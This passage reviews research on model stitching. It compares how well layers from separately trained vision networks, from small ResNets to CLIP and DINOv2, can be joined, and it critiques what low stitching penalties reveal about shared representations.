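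Neither group tested how far this extends across designs. Csiszárik and colleagues credit Bansal and colleagues with stitching a transformer to a ResNet, but Bansal and colleagues' paper describes no such experiment. They stitched networks that share a design and differ at most in width, and they warn that stitching across designs "can be tricky".

### Networks that learned without labels

Changing how the sender is trained gives a stronger test of the Anna Karenina scenario. Self-supervised methods train a network on photographs without labels. One of them, SimCLR, trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods, SwAV and DINO, and stitched their early layers into an ordinary supervised ResNet-50.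 The self-supervised networks used labels only to train a final linear classifier, so all the sender layers were trained without labels.

Stitching added at most about 5 percentage points of error at any layer. Part of this may reflect the quality of the sender's features rather than their compatibility with the receiver. The SimCLR network was only 68.8% accurate by itself, while the others were between 74% and 76%. Near the output, the receiver would probably lose several points of accuracy even if SimCLR's representation were translated perfectly.

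A repeat of the comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s also included CKA. CKA between the SimCLR network and the supervised one ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, which suggested that they differed more than two supervised networks do. But the networks stitched well in both directions, with penalties of at most 3 points, in the same range as those between two supervised networks.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two representations differ only "superficially", in directions that do not matter for classification. They are judging what counts as superficial by one task, sorting photographs into ten categories. The difference in CKA might come from information about pose or background, and a task that needed this information could have produced a high penalty. In their preprint, they call stitching a "much better suited tool" than similarity scores such as CKA. In the published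 version, they make the weaker and more defensible claim that it can be better suited in various scenarios.

### Poor labels and better senders

Bansal and colleagues trained several senders on uninformative labels. One was the network described above, which learned only to tell animals from objects. For the others, they gave random labels to 10%, 50% or 100% of the training images. They then stitched each sender into a receiver trained on the correct labels.

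When the sender was trained with 10% or 50% random labels, the first half of its layers worked about as well as the receiver's own, but with 100% random labels they did not. That failure makes the other results more convincing because it shows that some senders fail in the first half of the network, even though untrained senders do well at the earliest layers.

In the second half, the quality of the labels mattered more. Bansal and colleagues claim that different kinds of training lead to similar representations in the early layers, but say that the details of training can affect the later ones. The evidence therefore supports the Anna Karenina scenario less than its name suggests. Networks trained in different ways agree most reliably in the early layers, where agreement is also easiest to get.

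For the second prediction, they trained senders on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and stitched each into a receiver trained on 10,000. The sender trained on 25,000 lowered the receiver's error. They point out that this was not guaranteed. A network trained on little data might have learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky, while one trained on more data learned features such as a furry ear, which the weaker receiver could not have used. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 photographs fell as low as 0 at some layers, even though the sender trained on 25,000 worked better in the receiver than the receiver's own early layers.

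The amount of data used to train the sender mattered most in the middle layers, where performance fell quickly as the data shrank. At the first few layers, all three senders did about equally well. Using this finding, Bansal and colleagues took roughly half of a network's layers, at the two ends, from networks trained on only 5,000 photographs, froze them, and trained the middle layers on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 points of a normally trained network's according to the main text, or about 3 according to the appendix.

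Wider senders also improved narrower receivers, but narrow senders did not improve wide receivers. Layers taken after 160 passes through the data likewise improved the 80-pass version of the network. Both sets of layers apparently came from a single training run, however, so this result is little evidence of whether separate runs arrive at the same features.

### Matching answers without matching activations

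Bansal and colleagues varied the networks, while Csiszárik and colleagues mostly varied the stitching layer. The latter group compared task loss matching with direct matching on two CIFAR-10 classifiers (a ten-layer network called Tiny-10 and a ResNet-20) and on Inception V1, a larger network that they trained to recognise facial attributes.

Task loss matching nearly restored the receiver's accuracy at most depths of the ResNet-20. Direct matching did much worse overall. It worked fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. Task loss matching did worst after the first convolution, where it reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy, so early layers are not always the easiest to exchange. This is possibly because the first layer has only 16 channels, since Csiszárik and colleagues also found that wider networks stitched better.

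In another experiment, the stitching layer started from the direct-matching solution and was then trained by task loss matching. As the stitched model's performance improved, its activations at the join became less like the receiver's, both by CKA and by squared error. The squared error had to rise, because training started from its minimum. But the experiment shows that the stitching layer that best reproduces the receiver's activations is not the one that performs best on the task.

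Lenc and Vedaldi had seen the same thing within a single network. They turned photographs upside down and trained a linear map to correct AlexNet's activations for the change. From the third convolutional layer onwards, a map trained on the class labels led to fewer classification errors than one trained to reproduce the original activations, even though it reproduced them less accurately.

In a further experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet to itself, starting with a stitching layer that changed nothing, and then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. When an ordinary stitching layer joined separately trained ResNets, CKA averaged 0.92. The receiver's later layers thus worked about as well on a distorted version of their own input, even though it was less similar to the original than another network's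 translated activations usually are.

Csiszárik and colleagues present this result as a warning that CKA does not necessarily indicate how well a stitched model will perform. The result also supports Balogh and Jelasity's objection to task loss matching, since the receiver still classified images correctly from activations quite unlike its own.

In the later layers, a stitching layer restricted to rotating the activations did as well as the best unrestricted linear map when both were fitted by direct matching. When 80 to 90% of the stitching layer's weights were forced to zero, direct matching failed badly, although task loss matching still found a usable map. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that neurons in the two networks do not typically correspond one to one. A feature that one network stores in a single neuron may be spread over several in the other.

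There isn't always a single correct way to map one network's representations to another's. In one experiment, researchers trained several stitching layers between the same two Tiny-10 networks and averaged the weights of pairs that worked well. At most depths the average also worked, but at the first three layers it often did not, so the successful stitching layers there were different solutions rather than small variations on one. The weights of one successful stitching layer are therefore not enough to determine which of the sender's features corresponds to which of the receiver's.

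### From ImageNet objects to faces

Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched networks trained for different tasks. The sender was an Inception V1 trained on ImageNet. The receiver had the same design but was trained on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They call the receiver "randomly initialized", meaning that its training on CelebA started from random weights rather than from weights already trained on ImageNet.

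Even at the last join, the stitched model kept 97.02% of the receiver's accuracy, a relative drop of 3%. But many of the attributes are rare or very common, so always guessing the more frequent answer is right 80.5% of the time. The intact receiver is right 91.86% of the time. Guessing alone therefore earns a relative accuracy of 87.63%, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out, and a fairer measure is how much of the receiver's advantage over guessing survives:

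$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{relative accuracy}-87.63}{100-87.63}$$

The table applies this formula to three of the nine layers they tested, from early to late.

| Layer | Relative accuracy, direct matching | Share kept | Relative accuracy, task loss matching | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 97.72% | 82% | 99.77% | 98% |
| 4d | 93.45% | 47% | 98.42% | 87% |
| 5b | 95.57% | 64% | 97.02% | 76% |

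By this measure, the 3% drop at the last layer is about a quarter of the receiver's improvement over guessing. Two networks trained on CelebA stitched at the same layer with no drop. The ImageNet features are still surprisingly useful for faces, but the drop grows with depth, as it did for the Places sender and AlexNet.

### Shared data and shared labels

Results from two independent groups support the claim that networks of the same design are interchangeable in the following sense. For the task tested and photographs like those in the test set, a simple map lets one network's later layers use the output of another's early layers with a stated loss of accuracy. The results do not explain why the networks are interchangeable.

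In most of the experiments, the sender and receiver had the same design and learned by a similar procedure from the same kind of photographs. The experimenters also used such photographs, with the labels the receiver had learned, to train the stitching layer and score the stitched model. Any of these shared factors could produce a low penalty.

Bansal and colleagues trained the two networks on separate photographs, so the networks cannot agree merely because they memorised the same images. But there is still the problem from the two-bit example, where cues that always occur together are interchangeable. If cows stand on grass in nearly every photograph, both training sets and the test set contain that correlation, and we cannot tell from a low penalty whether either network responds to the cow or to the grass.

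The self-supervised senders were trained without labels, so their compatibility with the receiver can't come from training both networks on the same labels, though it could still come from training both on the same photographs. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that supervised and self-supervised networks strike a similar balance between texture and shape and make similar errors. If both kinds of network learned to rely on the same textures, that would make them stitch well.

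The experimenter's choices can also create agreement. AlexNet's error on mirror images is 44%, almost the same as on normal photographs, but it rises to 75% when the photographs are upside down. Lenc and Vedaldi explain that the network learned to ignore mirroring during training. Bansal and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 ResNets on randomly mirrored photographs. Any two of these networks would both be insensitive to mirroring because of that choice, whatever else they had in common.

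The experiments with the Places and ImageNet senders come closest to separating these causes, because the sender and receiver learned from different photographs. These are also the experiments in which the late layers fit badly, as one would expect if shared data accounted for much of the agreement elsewhere. But the sender's task changed along with its photographs, so either could be responsible. Separating the causes requires networks whose differences are known beforehand, or test images in which the usual cues conflict. Later experiments of this kind, some with adversarially trained networks, have cast doubt on low penalties as evidence of similarity.

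## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Several groups have tested stitching on cases with a known answer. For example, a layer is more similar to itself than to any other layer, and a network trained only on patches of plain colour has not learned the shapes of digits. The usual form of stitching gets both kinds of case wrong, and a 2026 version corrects some of the errors.

### Finding the matching layer

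Hernandez and colleagues stitched networks at all depths, whereas Bansal and colleagues had stitched them at matching depths. They trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of the sender to every block of the receiver (a block is a small group of layers). Each sender block fitted every receiver block at the same relative depth or earlier, with an accuracy of nearly 90%, although they had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. Stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitching layer was not solving the task by itself.

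This may only mean that a late layer still determines the class. Hernandez and colleagues also tested their other explanation, the "hacking hypothesis" that the stitching layer finds unrealistic activations that happen to work. They trained a second set of stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's own activations. If the hypothesis were right, the ordinary stitching layers' squared error against those activations should have been many orders of magnitude larger than the second set's. It was usually larger, but not by as much or as consistently as they had hoped, so they drew no conclusion.

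To turn the puzzle into a scored test, Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. They stitched every block of a network to every block of the same network and measured how often a block's best match was itself. They also stitched between networks, where the right answer was the block at the same position. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications. Direct matching appears twice because it can be scored by the accuracy of the stitched model or by the error in reproducing the receiver's activations.

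| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | ViT-Ti, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by activation error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
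| Random choice | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

With task loss matching, only 29 of the 120 transformer blocks were most similar to themselves. Balogh and Jelasity had started the stitching layer from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a block is joined to itself. The layer therefore started with the right map, and training moved it away.

Stitching fails this test partly because its scores are too close together to rank the blocks reliably. If eight different blocks all give the stitched model nearly the receiver's full accuracy, small random differences in training determine which one ranks first. A block may therefore stitch into itself almost perfectly and still not rank first. But a measure that gives all eight blocks nearly the same score cannot support a claim that two layers do the same job.

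Direct matching scored by activation error can't fail the test within one network, because mapping a layer to itself leaves an error of zero. The perfect scores in the first two columns are therefore weak evidence for the method, and only the comparison between networks tests it.

### Activations that the receiver never produces

To explain the failures, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether task loss matching feeds the receiver activations that it would not produce by itself. For each layer they trained a separate detector network on the receiver's normal activations, first to name the class of the image. They then fine-tuned it to separate activations caused by CIFAR-10-like images from activations caused by unrelated pictures, using a quantity called energy:

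$$E=-\log\sum_{c}e^{z_c}$$

Here $z_c$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$, so the energy is low when at least one class has a high score. Finally, they ran the detector on the stitched activations for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured how often a stitched activation had a higher energy than a normal one. A result of 0.5 means the energy does not distinguish the two kinds of activation, and 1 means it separates them completely.

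Under task loss matching, many layer pairs scored close to 1 while the stitched model's accuracy remained excellent. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some late layers received abnormal activations even when joined to themselves. A ResNet whose layers all had the same height and width gave the same result, so resizing activations between layers was not the cause.

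This is much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than the squared errors were. But the detector measures only how reliably one can tell stitched activations from normal ones, not how large the difference is or what information the stitched ones contain. A stitching layer might pass on genuine information from the sender in a form that the receiver never produces.

Direct matching fixes much of this problem. When it produced abnormal activations, accuracy was low, so high accuracy indicated normal activations. Between separately trained ResNets, it picked the right block 92.5% of the time when judged by activation error and 66.4% when judged by accuracy, compared with 35.3% for task loss matching.

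The repair mostly fails between transformers. Direct matching found the right block 11.85% of the time when scored by accuracy, compared with 8.33% for random choice. Scoring by activation error raised this to only 25.19%, and CKA did little better. Neighbouring transformer blocks may be much alike, in which case the "right" answer is less certain between two networks than within one.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether direct matching tracks what a linear probe can read from a representation, using ResNets and transformers on three datasets. In one test they removed more and more dimensions from a layer, and in another they compared layers across depths and random starts. When they scored direct matching by stitched accuracy, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and differences in probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second. Activation error,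 which is the better score for identifying layers, was less dependable here, and for ResNets on ImageNet it showed no significant correlation in the second test.

### Senders that know only colour

Layer identification tests whether stitching is sensitive to depth. Smith and colleagues tested whether it is sensitive to cues. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and gave the images coloured backgrounds. In the version they call Correlated, every digit has its own colour, so that either the colour or the shape is enough to name the class. They trained ResNet-18s on versions in which only one cue worked:

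- Digit: the background colour is random and the label is the digit.
- Colour: the digit is random and the label is the background colour.
- Colour-Only: the image is a patch of colour with no digit, and the label is the colour.

Smith and colleagues built the two-bit example from the theory with real networks. They used the Digit network as the receiver, and trained and tested the stitching layer on the Correlated images. The Digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. With a Colour sender attached before the first block, the stitched model reached 99.9%, and a Colour-Only sender did just as well. Stitched models with Colour senders were more accurate than the receiver alone at all five joins tested. On the usual interpretation of stitching, these results would mean that a representation of colour is compatible with a representation of shape.

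One objection is that the Colour network's early layers may pass on the shapes of digits, which were present in its training images, even though its later layers ignore them. A second objection is that untrained senders also beat the receiver's accuracy when Smith and colleagues tested them as a control on the Correlated images. An experimenter who ran that control would have known that the low penalty was not evidence of compatible representations in this case.

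Smith and colleagues think that the untrained senders strengthen their case. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 identified the colour of a plain patch with 100% accuracy at every depth. Random layers evidently keep different colours well apart, which is all the stitching layer needs. Smith and colleagues are right that a low penalty does not imply that both networks use the same cue. But the untrained-sender control catches this case because colour is an unusually easy cue, and it would not catch a sender that had to learn its cue.

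The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that a negative penalty identifies the better representation. The intact Colour-Only network classifies 68.6% of the Correlated images correctly. With Digit as the sender and Colour-Only as the receiver, the stitched model scores 98.5%, so Digit seems to have the better representation. But when the roles are reversed, accuracy rises from the Digit network's 97.8% to 99.9%, which suggests that Colour-Only has the better one. Stitching Digit into itself also raises its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%. Bansal and colleagues intended the stitching layer only to align representations, but here it also improves the model. An experimenter should therefore stitch the receiver into itself and subtract any gain this produces before crediting a sender with an improvement.

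### Noise, birdsong and shifted labels

To rule out leaks, Smith and colleagues removed the receiver's cue from the data. They attached a Colour-Only sender to a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, then trained and tested the stitching layer on patches of plain colour that contained no digits. The stitched model still reached 100% accuracy at every join.

This experiment departs from the standard procedure in that the receiver had never learned to classify colours. Its output for "3" stood for whichever colour shared that label. Most of the later experiments have the same feature, and the table marks which ones. The table also gives two baselines. The first is the intact receiver's accuracy on the data used for stitching, which is the baseline in the definition of the penalty. The second is its accuracy on its own task, which is usually higher. Smith and colleagues mostly compare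 with the second. A dash means that they give no figure. "Stylized" is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape.

| Sender and receiver | Data for the stitching layer | Had the receiver learned this task? | Stitched accuracy, first join to last | Receiver on the same data | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour into Digit | digits with matching colours | yes, by shape | 99.9% at the first join, above the receiver at all | 97.8% | – |
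| Colour-Only into MNIST | patches of colour | no | 100% at all | – | 99.0% |
| Noise clusters into ImageNet | 1,000 clusters of noise | no | 4.8% to 100% | – | 76.1% |
| ImageNet into birdsong | photographs from ten ImageNet classes | no | 15.4% to 88.4% | 6.6% | 78.0% |
| MNIST into itself, labels shifted | digits with the wrong labels | no | lower at first, about equal later | – | 99% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | ordinary photographs | same classes, different images | 58.4% to 74.3% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
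| Stylized into ImageNet | stylized images | same classes, different images | 10.6% to 49.2% | 7.2% | 76.1% |

The noise experiment uses no sender network. Smith and colleagues drew one random vector per class, matching the receiver's input size at the join, and made thousands of examples per class by adding a little noise to it. For the ImageNet receiver, a ResNet-50, the stitched accuracy was below 5% at the first two joins, 96.6% before the third block, and 100% from the fourth block on. The usable-information formula predicts such a result because the clusters make the label perfectly readable and the formula has no term for their source.

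A little geometry explains why it works. Suppose that the sender's activations form $k$ tight clusters with centres $c_1,\dots,c_k$, and that the receiver has, for each of its $k$ classes, some activation $t_i$ that leads to a confident answer. If the centres do not all fit into a flat subspace of fewer than $k-1$ dimensions, there is always an affine map with

$$T(c_i)=t_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

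Random centres in a space of at least $k-1$ dimensions almost always meet this condition. The last layer of a ResNet-50 before the classifier has 2,048 dimensions, more than enough for 1,000 classes. A 1×1 convolution is less flexible than a full affine map because it must apply the same map at every position in the image. This may partly explain the failures at the first two joins, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have fixed them.

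Smith and colleagues also tested the explanation by widening the clusters until they began to overlap. The stitched accuracy of an MNIST receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, below the intact network's 98%. By adjusting the clusters' width, an experimenter can therefore give pure noise almost any penalty. Smith and colleagues describe the stitching layer and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe", which checks whether the sender's activations form separable groups.

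The results of their birdsong experiment indicate that the birdsong network was the receiver, although some of their wording suggests it was the sender. They had trained a ResNet-50 to identify ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound), with 78.0% accuracy. They attached it to an ImageNet network and trained the stitching layer on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, pairing each class with a species. The stitched model reached 75.6% accuracy at the second-to-last join and 88.4% at the last.

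Only the last join beats the 78.0% baseline. Stitching there amounts to training a new final layer for the sender, so the 88.4% mainly measures how well ImageNet features separate ten ImageNet classes. The earlier join is better evidence that a receiver can process photographs with layers trained on birdsong.

In the shifted-label test, Smith and colleagues cut a single MNIST network in two and stitched it back together with every label moved up by one, so the correct answer for a picture of a 0 was "1". At the later joins, the stitched model did about as well as the original network, and other shifts gave similar results. This shows that the labels determine which of the sender's clusters is matched to which of the receiver's, so the low penalty would not be evidence that an activation means the same thing on both sides of the join. The test doesn't address networks with different information,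 because the sender and receiver are the same network.

Smith and colleagues attribute the failed stitch from Stylized to ImageNet to the sender's low accuracy. The Stylized network by itself classifies only 56.2% of stylized images correctly, so a stitched model that depends on it has little chance of reaching the 76.1% baseline. At the last join, the stitched model reached 49.2%, not far below the sender's own accuracy. Against the lower baseline, the ImageNet network's 7.2% accuracy on stylized images, the stitch succeeded at every join. The choice of baseline and the difficulty of the sender's task can therefore explain the result, so the failure is not clear evidence that the method detected the networks' known preference for different cues.

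Autoencoders, like classifiers, can be stitched in this way. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Smith and colleagues attached an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for handwritten digits, and the stitched model turned pictures of clothing into recognisable digits.

It is debatable how far these results count against ordinary stitching experiments. A defender of the method can fairly reply that nobody compares classifiers by training the stitching layer on a task that is new to the receiver. Only the Colour and Digit experiment follows the standard procedure with a fully known answer, and there the results for untrained senders reveal the problem. But the other experiments show what the stitching layer can do, and nothing in the standard procedure prevents it from doing the same when the labels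 are the receiver's own. Smith and colleagues extend their criticism to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks converge on a shared model of reality.

### Testing what the sender ignores

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that the failures occur because standard stitching checks only whether the sender's activations lead to the right output on the available images, and not which changes to an image the sender ignores. When colour and shape always change together, stitching can't distinguish a network that relies on colour, and so ignores changes of shape, from one that relies on shape.

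They therefore add a requirement, which they call forward–backward compatibility. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that the sender represents identically at the join:

$$f_{\le i}(x')=f_{\le i}(x)$$

When the sender produces the same activations for two inputs, the stitched model must give the same output for both. If the stitched model accurately reflects the receiver's behavior, the intact receiver should also treat the two inputs alike, which means it must share the sender's invariances.

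Applying the requirement takes pairs of inputs that look different but have the same representation. These are called identically represented inputs, a concept from earlier work by Nanda and colleagues.

1. Take a training image $x$ and record the sender's activations at the join.
2. Start a second image, $x'$, as random noise. Adjust its pixels over 200 small steps until the sender's activations for $x'$ nearly match those for $x$.
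3. Repeat this for every training image.
4. Train the stitching layer on the new images, with the intact receiver's response to each new image as the target.
5. Test the stitched model on ordinary images, and measure how closely its output agrees with the intact receiver's.

The target in step 4 can be the receiver's output probabilities, its activations at the join, or its activations at several later layers. It can't be the true label, because the new image inherits its label from the original, and the test would then ignore the receiver's own response to the new image.

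For step 5, Athanasiadis and colleagues compare whole lists of class probabilities rather than top answers. If $g(x)$ is the list from the intact receiver and $h(x)$ the list from the stitched model, the agreement on one image is

$$\frac{g(x)^{\top}h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^{\top}g(x),\ h(x)^{\top}h(x)\big)}$$

It is 1 when the two lists are identical and close to 0 when they put their probability on different classes.

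The two-bit example shows why the test works. The sender keeps the shape $u$, the receiver keeps the faint pattern $v$, and the two bits are equal in every ordinary image. An input that the sender represents identically to the original has the same $u$, but its $v$ could be anything, because step 2 doesn't control it. The receiver's response depends on $v$, so the stitching layer can't predict it from $u$ alone and learns nothing useful. On ordinary images, the stitched model then does no better than chance, whereas standard stitching would be right every time.

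### Networks that rely on coloured pixels

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18s and CIFAR-10. The receiver was always an ordinary network. The sender was the receiver itself, a network with a different random start, a network trained with SimCLR, or a network trained on images to which they had added a few pixels whose colour indicated the class. The last network relied on those pixels so heavily that it was barely better than random guessing on unaltered images. For that sender, they trained and tested the stitching layer on images with the added pixels so that both networks had their usual cues.

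Standard stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders, whether the stitching layer was trained on labels, on the receiver's outputs or on its activations. Direct matching therefore did not prevent misleadingly high agreement in these experiments. It corrects the choice of layer, but it still uses only images in which the two cues coincide.

With identically represented inputs, agreement for the shortcut network soon fell to chance. As expected, agreement for the other senders fell more steeply for the differently initialised network than for the receiver itself, and more steeply still for the SimCLR network. Training on true labels, used as a control, still gave high agreement on the new images, so these images had kept the information the sender needed to recognise the class.

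A second experiment used cues that neither network had learned. The sender was trained on a different task, ten classes of ImageNet, and the coloured pixels appeared only in the images used to train the stitching layer. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured agreement on test images with the usual pixels, then subtracted the agreement after swapping the pixels between classes. A large difference means that the stitching layer itself had learned the shortcut, which happened with every standard objective. The difference was much smaller with identically represented inputs, and often close to zero.

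The results broadly held for another convolutional network and two transformers, and for larger images from 100 ImageNet classes. On transformers, however, training on the receiver's outputs still exploited the unseen pixels to some extent. With the larger transformer, this objective also failed a basic check, because the stitching layer could not recover the trivial map when the experimenters joined the network to itself. No single objective was best for all designs.

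The repaired test can't be applied to the clustered noise that Smith and colleagues tried, because there is no sender whose inputs one could adjust. They also tried shifted labels, but these cannot arise once the receiver's own responses replace the labels, because the target for a picture of a 0 is then the receiver's response to that picture.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the new images start as noise and need not resemble anything a camera would record. Two networks might use the same cues on real photographs but respond differently to these images because each has its own blind spots. Either such blind spots or a difference in cues could explain the decline for two networks that differ only in their random initialization. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of similarity to settle such questions, and that they tested only image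 classifiers.

### Adversarially trained networks

The stricter test also changed a published finding. Very small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training includes such altered images in the training data, and the resulting networks are called robust. Researchers had reason to think that robust networks represent images differently, for example because an image can be reconstructed from a robust network's representation but not from an ordinary one's. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched the two kinds together in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*. They found differences, but according to Athanasiadis and colleagues' summary, the networks appeared functionally similar when the stitching layer was trained on true labels.

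Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ordinary and two robust networks, treating normal and adversarial images separately. When they trained the stitching layer to match the receiver's activations, standard stitching again suggested that all combinations were compatible on both kinds of image. With identically represented inputs, robust and ordinary networks differed, even on normal images. Agreement was consistently highest between the two robust networks.

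The revised finding is that ordinary and robust networks can exchange layers on ordinary images but ignore different things. Athanasiadis and colleagues also take their results to support a 2022 proposal by Jones and colleagues that robust networks converge on a shared representation. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) disputes that proposal, objecting that the original evidence compared representations rather than predictions and relied on CKA, which has known flaws. The new stitching results measure agreement in predictions and do not use CKA, but they are based on few networks and fairly small datasets.

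### Exchanging only the activity that matters

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses a causal test instead of stitching. A stitched model replaces the receiver's activations with translated ones, and Grant points out two weaknesses in this. The stitching layer can use activity that has no effect on the sender's own behaviour, such as shape information that a colour network encodes but does not use. It also needs to find only one activation that works for each answer, however much the receiver's activations normally vary.

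Model Alignment Search learns a rotation for each network that separates the activity affecting its behaviour from the rest. The experimenter then runs the two networks on different inputs and replaces only that part of the second network's activity with the first's. If the networks encode the information in the same way, the second should now behave as though it had received the first one's input. Grant does this in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worse direction.

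The difference shows up in small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) trained to count by reading a number of items and then producing the same number of responses. Stitching worked almost perfectly even when the map could carry only two dimensions, while copying the relevant activity took about four. Stitching thus needed fewer dimensions than the networks' own behaviour seems to require. In other experiments, the method showed that networks trained on different number tasks, such as counting and rounding to the nearest multiple of three, encoded numbers differently.

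Most of Grant's tasks are simple, and he notes that the method may not remove all the irrelevant activity. It is still a stricter test than stitching, because the copied part has to work alongside the receiver's own activations.

### Shared cues, with or without a person

A high score on identically represented inputs is evidence that the receiver ignores every cue the sender ignores, but not that the sender ignores every cue the receiver ignores. Suppose that the sender keeps both bits, shape and pattern, and the receiver keeps only the pattern. Inputs with the same representation in the sender then have the same pattern, so the receiver responds to them in the same way and the pair passes. The sender may nevertheless rely on shape. To argue that two networks depend on the same cues, an experimenter has to repeat the test with their roles swapped. Forward–backward compatibility does not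 include this swap, despite its name.

Two networks can pass in both directions without having anything in common with a person. The tests compare a network's response only with another network's, although one could also show the generated images to people and ask what they see. For example, if the network that recognises cats by the colour of a few added pixels is stitched into an exact copy of itself, a stitching layer that changes nothing meets the forward–backward requirement perfectly, but neither copy can recognise a cat once the pixels are removed.

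## Stitching foundation models and carrying labelled features across

The image classifiers in the earlier experiments were small, and most were trained on a single dataset. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Researchers have put a lot of work into finding and naming features inside a few of them. Stitching might let people carry those names from a labelled model, A, to a new model, B, instead of labelling B from scratch. This relay argument needs more evidence than a low penalty when A is stitched to B.

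### Four vision models with different training

Mai and colleagues stitched four large 24-layer vision transformers. CLIP was trained to match about 400 million images with their captions. SigLIP 2 was also trained on images paired with text, with extra objectives such as writing captions. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images without text or labels, and DINOv3 is its successor. The main test set, fMoW, contains satellite photographs of 62 kinds of place, such as airfields and hospitals.

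Neither of the usual objectives worked well. Direct matching brought the activations at the join very close to the receiver's, but the receiver's later layers amplified the small remaining errors. With task loss matching and an early join, the gradient must pass back through some twenty frozen layers to reach the only trainable layer.

Mai and colleagues therefore compared the two models at the end of the receiver rather than at the join. If $g_{>j}$ stands for the receiver's layers from the join up to its final features, the stitching layer minimises the average of

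$$\lVert g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g_{>j}(g_{\le j}(x))\rVert^2$$

Like direct matching, this needs no labels, but it ignores errors at the join that have no effect later on and heavily penalises those the receiver would amplify.

The four models output features rather than categories, so the experimenters trained a linear classifier on the final features of each intact and each stitched model. Intact SigLIP 2 reached 53.5% on fMoW and intact DINOv2 46.7%. Subtracting the stitched accuracies from these figures gives the penalties in percentage points:

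| Sender and receiver | Objective | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 | match at the join | 4.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 | match final features | 2.1 | 0.4 | −2.6 | 2.5 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| SigLIP 2 into DINOv2 | match final features | 0.3 | −0.4 | 3.4 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −4.1 |

With final-feature matching, the two models are about as compatible as the small classifiers were, despite their different training. The test set has only 1,612 photographs, so one percentage point is about 16 photographs and the smaller differences may be due to chance. Stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 gives higher accuracy than the reverse because SigLIP 2 is the better receiver to begin with. The penalties don't support Mai and colleagues' claim that this direction is more effective.

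They also trained stitching layers on 1.1 million general images rather than images from the test task. At layer 22, accuracy on satellite photographs fell by less than a point. Accuracy on 106 species of moths and butterflies stayed level in one direction and rose by 2.2 points in the other. This is better evidence of general compatibility than a low penalty on one task, because the stitching layer was trained on neither the task's labels nor its images. But the stitching layer was a nonlinear network, and at layer 22 of 24, few of the receiving network's layers remain.

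### How much the added layer contributes

In a second stage, Mai and colleagues also trained the stitching layer on the fMoW labels. SigLIP 2 stitched into DINOv2 at layer 22 then reached 72.2%, 25.5 points above intact DINOv2. The self-stitched control, DINOv2 with the same layer added, reached 69.9%. So 23.2 of the 25.5 points came from adding and training a layer, and 2.3 came from using SigLIP 2 as the sender.

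The 2.3-point gain amounts to 37 more photographs correct overall. The stitched model got 163 right that the DINOv2 control got wrong, but missed 126 that the control got right.

If a stitched model matches the receiver's control, the sender's activations are as useful to the receiver as the receiver's own. The stitched model has to beat both controls to support the further claim that stitching combines the strengths of two models. The table gives each stitched model's margin, in points, over the better of its two controls on fMoW.

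| Sender and receiver | Layer 6 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| SigLIP 2 into DINOv2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 into CLIP | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| CLIP into DINOv2 | 4.6 | 2.7 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| SigLIP 2 into CLIP | 9.3 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| CLIP into SigLIP 2 | −2.2 | 5.8 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
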